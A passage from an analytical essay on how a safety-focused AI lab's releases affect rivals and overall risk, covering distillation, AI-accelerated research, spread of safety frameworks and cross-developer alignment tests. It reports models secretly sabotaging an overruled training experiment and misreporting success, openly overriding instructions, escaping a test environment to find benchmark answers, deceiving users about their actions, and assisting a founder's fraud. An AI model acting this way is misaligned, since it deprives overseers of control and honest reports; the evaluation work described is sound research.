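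OpenAI's own products give Christiano some support. For most of 2022 its leading commercial language model, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate answers that people had written or given top ratings, without reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's tests, models that were then trained with reinforcement learning did better. It therefore seems likely, though nobody can test it, that somebody would have sold a popular chatbot without RLHF, perhaps a little later or with a somewhat worse product.

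Christiano's point that others would have developed RLHF also weakens the case that developing it improved safety. Any company selling a chatbot to the public would have had to stop it from insulting customers or ignoring their instructions. If competitors would soon have invented RLHF for that reason, its inventors did little either to speed up the field or to make it safer.

### Distillation

Distillation depends on release more directly than any other channel, because a rival must get a model's answers before it can train on them. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it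 in their terms of use.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how Chinese developers use American models to train their own. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on the method could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

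Anthropic has described the same thing happening to Claude. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It also reported that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is right, each release by a careful lab also gives its rivals better outputs to train their own models on.

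The two sides disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their own work. Neither gave Reuters a figure for distillation's share of the progress.

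The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a developer gained from them, because it may learn more from a few well-chosen answers than from millions of others. Distillation also cannot transfer all of a leading model's abilities, and it still requires a good deal of computing power. A convincing estimate would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on American models' outputs.

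tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related point about policy. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on domestic chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. What matters for a slowdown, they argue, is how large the gap would become if American companies slowed down, and today's gap doesn't answer that. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and is comparatively easy to restrict. A lab that made its models harder to distil would weaken this objection to releasing them without having to stop selling them. However, fraudulent accounts make such restrictions difficult to enforce.

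### AI that helps build AI

A frontier model can also speed up work on its successor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this effect. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

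The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

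Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company therefore treats information about how it works as something that could speed up its rivals. The redactions show a little restraint, but they also prevent outsiders from fully checking the estimate.

Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company meets it when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on forecasts for future models and the general pace of its work, not on results from current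 models.

The timing of that decision is open to dispute. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

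Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from more computing and from better methods. If each had contributed half and computing kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If both matter equally and the experimental computing does not increase, effective labour has to rise ninefold (three squared). Cotra considers a range of assumptions, allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

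None of this requires a release, because Anthropic gets the benefit by building models and using them internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows a clear acceleration only when the data include unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep improving their successors.) The data on public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. A lab that withheld its models could therefore still hasten the arrival of the systems it fears, as long as it had money for computing.

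Releases do matter here indirectly, because they help pay for that computing and let rivals use the same tools. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, partly because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI said that evaluating competitors' systems was standard practice. Anthropic can refuse such customers, but this is harder to enforce when they hide who they are.

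METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving, not how much Anthropic speeds up other developers. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Neither explanation involves Anthropic speeding up its rivals. If Anthropic's own pace determines when the decisive system arrives, though, a year at double speed would remove a year of preparation. If each lost year raises everyone's risk by a tenth, as assumed earlier for illustration, that would use up half of the one-fifth margin.

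Researchers have quantified parts of two of the six channels, distillation and AI research done by AI. But no one has published a measurement of how much one lab's releases speed up other labs through any of the six.

| Channel | Does it need a release? | Best evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing what works | Often, though a paper can be enough | Larger models after GPT-3; reasoning models after o1 | How soon rivals would have got there alone |
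| Provoking rivals | Usually, though rumours can be enough | Google's reversal after ChatGPT; OpenAI's forecasts | The effect of an ordinary release |
| Drawing in money | No, but sales help greatly | Revenue, funding and computing orders | How much is additional, and how much rivals lose |
| Spreading know-how and staff | No | Individual papers and job moves | How much time they saved |
| Distillation | Yes, at least to some customers | Reported accounts and exchanges; published training projects | Its share of the catch-up |
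| AI that helps build AI | No | METR's estimate of Anthropic's own pace | Any effect on other developers |

### Did Claude 3 break an understanding?

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had agreed to limit its effect on the race. On 4 March 2024, the company released Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet. It said that Opus outperformed its peers on most common tests. On a set of very difficult science questions, Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 scored 35.7%. Many people on LessWrong objected that Anthropic was supposed to stay behind the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had gotten the impression from conversations with Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others in the AI safety community remembered hearing similar things from staff, and some said this had influenced their decision to support the company or work there.

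Anthropic's defenders answered that it had never published such a promise. Its safety framework, adopted in September 2023, made further development conditional on safeguards and did not mention staying behind competitors. They also doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier by much. Anthropic had compared Opus with the original, year-old GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released a stronger version. Google had launched a competitor, Gemini Ultra, a month before Claude 3. In late March Opus took first place in Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, but OpenAI regained it in April with an updated GPT-4.

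Claude 3 doesn't seem to have rushed OpenAI into releasing its next major model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. Only OpenAI's staff know, though, whether Claude 3 changed their plans or took resources away from safety.

The complaint about trust is stronger than the complaint about speed. In April 2023 TechCrunch published details of a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. The pitch also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. If Anthropic was giving safety-minded supporters the impression that it would hold back, it was giving investors a very different one. An unwritten understanding that depends on the word "meaningfully" is also nearly impossible to enforce. By 2026 the company had settled whether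 it would hold back by telling investors that its success depended on having the best frontier models.

### Labs founded to be the safer one

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as an alternative to Google, and some of its senior staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever announced a third such company, Safe Superintelligence, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until that was finished, so that commercial pressure would not affect its work.

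Safe Superintelligence suggests that a lab can affect the movement of money and people in the industry without releasing anything. It has nothing on sale, so rivals have no outputs to distil and no product to answer. Yet it raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion the following spring. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and, after failing, hired its chief executive, Gross. The founders' announcement had opened with "Superintelligence is within reach", which, coming from Sutskever, was itself a signal to investors and competitors.

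Founders of a new lab can argue that they add little to the field's total effort, since they would otherwise have stayed at their old employers. OpenAI lost much of the leadership of its GPT-3 project when Anthropic's founders left, which may have slowed OpenAI for a while. But OpenAI hired replacements, and both companies then raised money that a single company might not have raised. Researchers can use formal models of races to study whether an extra competitor raises the risk even when total effort stays the same.

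Of these companies, OpenAI probably had by far the largest effect. Hao argues that before ChatGPT no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to spend without limit on scaling up language models, and that OpenAI's combination of wealthy backers, ideology and Altman's talent for fundraising was unusual. Google, DeepMind and Huawei trained larger models before ChatGPT, which counts against the strongest version of this claim, but they built them after GPT-3. When Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023, ChatGPT had already shown that the market existed, and Google was already responding.

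Stopping releases now would not undo the acceleration that OpenAI's founders and the GPT-3 team caused. That history is a reason to doubt the next group that proposes to start a safer lab, especially if it would be early in a new line of research. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's next model, whose effect on rivals depends on what they can learn from it, how easily they can distil it, and what Anthropic funds with the revenue.

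## Do other developers copy a careful lab's safety practices?

A careful lab may speed up its rivals and still make them safer, if they copy its precautions. In the break-even calculation, even modest copying meant that the lab's releases could speed up rivals much more before increasing overall risk.

Anthropic hopes for what it calls a race to the top. When one company adopts a precaution and keeps selling its products, others find it harder to argue that the precaution costs too much. Customers can then ask other suppliers for it, recruits can choose employers that have it, journalists can ask why a company lacks it, and lawmakers can require it without fear of destroying the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named regulation, recruitment and customers among the pressures that would make competitors follow.

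Other developers are probably most likely to copy precautions that are cheap and easy to see. If a precaution is expensive, rivals may learn from the lab's example that they can get ahead by leaving it out. Customers also push hardest for fixes to faults that affect them. A programmer whose coding agent fakes a test result will complain and may switch supplier. That programmer has much less reason to ask how well the supplier guards against bioweapons, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

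### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented case is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before going further if tests showed that a model had passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons. OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both companies followed "within a few months", which describes OpenAI's three-month gap better than Google DeepMind's eight-month gap.

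Later in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined afterwards. Meta published its framework that February, seventeen months after Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 also published theirs that month, and Elon Musk's xAI published a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by March. The number had not grown a year later, when Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted eleven companies besides Anthropic.

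These dates suggest that governments had at least as much influence as Anthropic's example. Two companies followed Anthropic in the eight months before the Seoul summit. Half of the twelve frameworks came out in the month of a deadline the companies had agreed with governments.

Anthropic did not invent the idea of a responsible scaling policy alone. A week after Anthropic announced its policy, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general concept and credited the safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of its content. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties about such policies. It noted that a California state senator and the British technology secretary were already discussing responsible scaling, and that several AI companies had promised, in commitments announced by the White House, to test whether their models could copy themselves.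 That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November.

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that regulators could later draw on the companies' experience. Events have roughly followed this sequence, though whether the policies are good is a separate question.

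Anthropic's contribution was to turn the concept into a working policy at a company with products to sell. Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Anthropic probably led other companies to publish frameworks some months earlier and had a large effect on their form. Those companies would probably have published something without Anthropic's example, given how many governments were asking.

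### How good the copies are

A company can copy the title of a policy without copying much of its substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides, and who checks the decision). Two researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and two others reviewed the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

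| Company | First framework | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | 16% |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | 11% |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | 10% |
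| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% |

The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit average 29%, and the nine that published later average 16%. Government pressure therefore seems to have produced more frameworks, but less detailed ones. However, some of the later companies are small and do not build frontier models, so they may have less need for a detailed policy.

The scores are low partly because they are measured against a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. A company that adopted the best version of each element in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Even Anthropic falls 20 points short. If developers were copying and trying to exceed each other's practices, the good elements would spread and this gap would narrow. One set of scores cannot show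 whether the gap is narrowing, but it was still wide two years after the first framework appeared.

The gap is widest in governance, where a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies score zero for internal audit. Anthropic's policy has, from the start, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named executive who oversees compliance. Appointing one costs little compared with training a model, and competitors could read about the role in a public document. Yet while Anthropic scores 75% for having such an officer, three companies score 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median is zero. The role should have been among the easiest practices to copy, so its failure to spread is fairly strong evidence against the ambitious form of the race-to-the-top claim.

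Some companies have also retreated from safety commitments. xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose hacking skills exceeded the draft's thresholds. It did so without publishing the usual report on the model's safety tests, although its framework committed the company to sharing test results.

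Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company with good private practices and a vague document would score badly. They also checked whether a framework described a process, but didn't judge the quality of that process. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other assessors who look at more than frameworks rank Google DeepMind well above Meta. The exact order of the companies is therefore uncertain. The finding that nearly all the documents leave large gaps is much more certain, because the researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

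Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The new policy also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards, provided that it can do so at a similar cost. This commitment is the closest thing to a written rule for a race to the top, but it applies only to Anthropic.

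### Copying beyond frameworks

Stronger protection against bioweapons may be a better example, because it changes what a model's users can do. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including classifiers, which are separate models that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic later wrote that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers. OpenAI added comparable monitoring in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in biology. But OpenAI's own framework called for stronger safeguards at that level. The two companies may have added similar protections within months of each other because their models became dangerous at about the same time, rather than because one imitated the other.

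The practice of publishing specifications for how a model should behave developed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released part of its instructions to the people who rated ChatGPT's answers in February 2023. Anthropic published a short constitution for Claude that May, and OpenAI published its much more detailed Model Spec a year later. Anthropic followed with a far longer constitution in January 2026. Each company may have pushed the other to publish more, which would still count as a race to the top, though not one with a single careful leader.

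Methods have spread quickly in interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. In October 2023 Anthropic reported that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder could split a small language model's internal activity into parts that people could understand. It reported the same for a commercial Claude model in May 2024. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 two weeks later, and Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open models in July. Researchers outside the big companies had published the same idea shortly before Anthropic did, and one of Anthropic's founders, Chris Olah, had developed earlier methods at Google and OpenAI. This looks like the ordinary spread of a scientific result, which depended on publication. Rivals had little reason to resist, since anyone who builds models benefits from understanding them better.

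Shared testing is rarer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. The exercise shows that direct competitors can let each other look for faults, but because it required cooperation, it does not show one copying the other. Each company also draws criticism from the other. For example, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has publicly complained that Anthropic's tests for ruling out dangerous automation of AI research were not good enough.

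### Moonshot and the hacking data

All of these examples involve companies that already had safety teams. A case from October 2026 is more surprising because it involves Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which did not make the Seoul promise.

Moonshot found that its models were getting better at hacking as it trained them on more programming tasks. It traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. On its own test, in which a model has to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, a version trained with the security material and exercises solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%.

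Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled its failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still very capable, solving 81%. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot thus accepted a slightly worse result than a direct rival's on a skill that some customers want, so the step was more than symbolic. But the reduction was small compared with the improvement since K3.

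Moonshot could have learned from other labs. Before OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it filtered some material on biological and chemical weapons out of their training data and tested whether the models would add to the dangerous abilities already available. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after experimenting with ways to reduce its hacking skills during training. Both precedents closely resemble Moonshot's decision in method and reasoning. But Maier, who gives the most detailed account of the announcement, mentions no other lab as a model for the decision, so no public evidence links it to these precedents.

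Moonshot had other reasons to act. NIST, the US standards agency, had found K3 better at hacking than the previous leader among open-weight models. In August K3 drew more scrutiny after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips, and American security agencies had accused it of distillation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that China had published draft export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the release. A week is too short to retrain a model, so the draft's publication cannot have caused the cuts to hacking ability, although Moonshot may already have known that rules were coming.

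Moonshot stated only one connection to the leading labs, and it concerns their models' abilities. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under that rule, each more capable closed model raises the level of hacking skill that Moonshot considers acceptable to release. A careful lab's release could therefore loosen Moonshot's limit even if Moonshot had borrowed its methods from careful labs.

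### From company policy to law

Voluntary copying is slow, and it can miss the developers that most need it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), whose GLM-5.3 has safeguards that are easy to bypass. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. If one developer's system can cause a disaster by itself, better practice at the others does not reduce the risk from that developer.

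Supporters of the race to the top reply that voluntary practice is a first stage, because lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. California's history fits this argument. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols and exposed developers to lawsuits over serious harm. A year later, when twelve companies had published frameworks, Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

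Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. It is again unclear how much credit belongs to Anthropic, because METR had proposed frameworks as practice for regulation from the start, and Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, was already working on the subject in September 2023.

So far, the law has led few new companies to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all had one before SB 53 passed, so its main effect on them is to make a framework harder to abandon or ignore. The European code has done a little more. Mistral signed it after failing to keep the promise it made in Seoul, and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta signed none of it. American states and the European Union have much less power over a developer in Beijing whose models anyone can download.

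SB 53 also lets companies decide most of what their safety frameworks say. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company has more ways to break detailed promises than vague ones, so the law could discourage the precise commitments that the scoring study found missing. Such a fine is trivial for a company raising billions, but the publicity might matter.

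Anthropic itself reports mixed results. It counts the spread of frameworks and the new transparency laws as successes, but concedes that its thresholds did not persuade companies and governments to act together on the most serious risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. It also concluded that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, in which case it could not set an example by adopting them alone. For instance, protection against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic quoted.

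### Did the influence need frontier releases?

Copying counts in favor of releasing models only if it would not happen without the releases. Suppose that a careful lab's example cuts its rivals' risk by a twentieth. In the earlier illustration, where withholding models halves the lab's chance of building the decisive system, the overall risk with releases is then 24%. If the lab would have the same influence without releasing its models, withholding them leads to a risk of about 26.3%, so releasing is worthwhile only if it raises everyone's risk by less than about 9%. If the lab would have no such influence without releases, withholding leads to a risk of 27.5%, and the limit rises to about 15%.

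Frameworks seem to belong mostly to the first case. METR developed the concept with no model of its own to sell. When Anthropic published its policy, its best model was Claude 2, which was weaker than GPT-4. OpenAI's framework appeared three months before Claude 3 put Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic did not need the best product, though it did have a product on the market, and being a serious developer probably made its example more persuasive.

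Political influence is harder to classify. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before it became law. A large company's support makes it harder for opponents to argue that a law will ruin the industry, and Anthropic became large through revenue from its releases. But academics and non-profits also shaped the bill, and no one can say whether it would have failed without Anthropic's endorsement.

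The argument that safety practices need releases is strongest for safeguards on products in use. A lab can test a bioweapon classifier privately to see what it blocks, but it needs customers to learn how often the classifier interrupts a legitimate biologist, how much it adds to the cost of each answer, and whether people will pay anyway. Competitors will want to know these things before they install one. A lab selling a model some months behind the frontier could show them this, as long as the model was dangerous enough to need the classifier.

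## Are the careful lab's models safer in use?

When a careful lab sells a model, some of its customers would otherwise have bought a competitor's. The argument for releasing assumes that this substitution makes the world safer, but the size of the benefit depends on how much lower the lab's risk is than its rivals'. In the break-even calculation, the substitution would offset a 20% increase in everyone's risk if the lab's own risk was half its rivals', but only about a 6% increase if its true risk was 25% against their 30%.

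### Three meanings of "safer"

A model may be safer because it doesn't lie to its user, fake results or take drastic steps when nobody has asked it to. It may be safer because it resists misuse, refusing to help with an attack or a fraud even when the user disguises the request. Or it may be safer because it stays under its developer's control, so that it doesn't evade monitoring and lets the developer correct it or shut it down.

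A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Steerability, for example, mostly helps with control but can make misuse easier. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a start-up and had paid himself $35,000 of its money. At the founder's request, the model sent eleven investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a list of assets. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

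In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 found stronger evidence of the fraud. It sent its findings to the lawyer and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop. A model that will work against its user on its own judgement is harder to control, and it will sometimes be wrong about the facts, though many people would call what GPT-5.5 did here better behaviour.

### What tests across developers found

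When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic looked for sabotage, self-preservation, help with misuse, and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. This included giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

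In OpenAI's tests, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false answers, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic's finding that o3 outperformed Anthropic's best model is fairly credible because it went against the company's interest. It also shows that models from one company can differ as much as models from different companies.

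Researchers can compare many more models with automated audits. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model simulates the user and the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long conversation, while other models score the transcripts. In the first audit, which covered 13 models, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of about 0.15 for misaligned behaviour (lower is better), about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the older GPT-4o scored about 0.42 to 0.44.

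Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise in January with newer models and 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario, and three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results and performed about equally well. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take surprising actions that nobody had requested. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, typically by acting on its own initiative and then misdescribing what it had done when questioned.

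These results suggest a real difference between Anthropic and some of its rivals, but little or none between Anthropic and OpenAI. Without Claude, many of Anthropic's customers would probably have used a model that scores about as well, since OpenAI sells some of the closest substitutes. For them, the most relevant row of the earlier table is the one in which the careful lab displaces another fairly careful developer and can raise everyone's risk by only about 7%.

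Anthropic built the test and ran both audits. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Recent Claude models voice this suspicion more often than Gemini 3 Pro does, so their scores may be more inflated. Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a check on the auditor's realism, which together cut Claude's stated suspicions by a median of 47%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, which is mildly reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without saying so.

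Companies can also tune their models to score well on audits. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition made models more aligned during 2025, since audit scores improved at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not at xAI. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, on automated auditing: "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". A metric helps engineers, but training towards it may improve a model's score more than its behaviour. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral.

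The newest of these comparisons, from July 2026, included two leading open-weight models. Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and AISI, gave each model the role of a research agent at an AI company. The agent's team was about to run a training experiment, and its managers had already overruled the agent's objection. Each model went through the scenario 20 times. In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros so that the training would have no effect, reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

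| Developer | Models | Runs | Secret sabotage | Unauthorised interference that the model disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8; Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | 40 | 11 | 16 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 20 | 0 | 3 |

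Claude never secretly sabotaged the work, but it openly overrode its instructions in 39% of runs, compared with 30% for OpenAI's models. Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the two newest Claude models in the table, did so in only 7 of their 40 runs. xAI has one of the worst reputations for safety, yet Grok rarely interfered, perhaps because it is less inclined to object to its orders. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these numbers because they refined the scenario mainly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and different wording might have led other models to interfere more.

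Company rankings cover more than how models behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) used a panel of seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), ahead of OpenAI (C, 2.28) and Google DeepMind (C, 2.01). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing catastrophe, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+.

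Most of the indicators concern practices such as whistleblower protection, transparency and outside testing. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. The "current harms" domain comes closer to measuring this because it includes several safety benchmarks. Anthropic got a B- in that domain, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, well above Meta's D-, although Meta ranked above both overall. A company with better policies may therefore sell models that do worse on this measure.

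### Who refuses a harmful request?

Models differ more in how well they resist misuse, and outside organisations have tested this. The research group FAR.AI measures how often a model tries to persuade someone when asked to, whether or not it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to argue for plainly harmful things, including mass murder and human trafficking, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on this test than Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had complied with 35% of requests.

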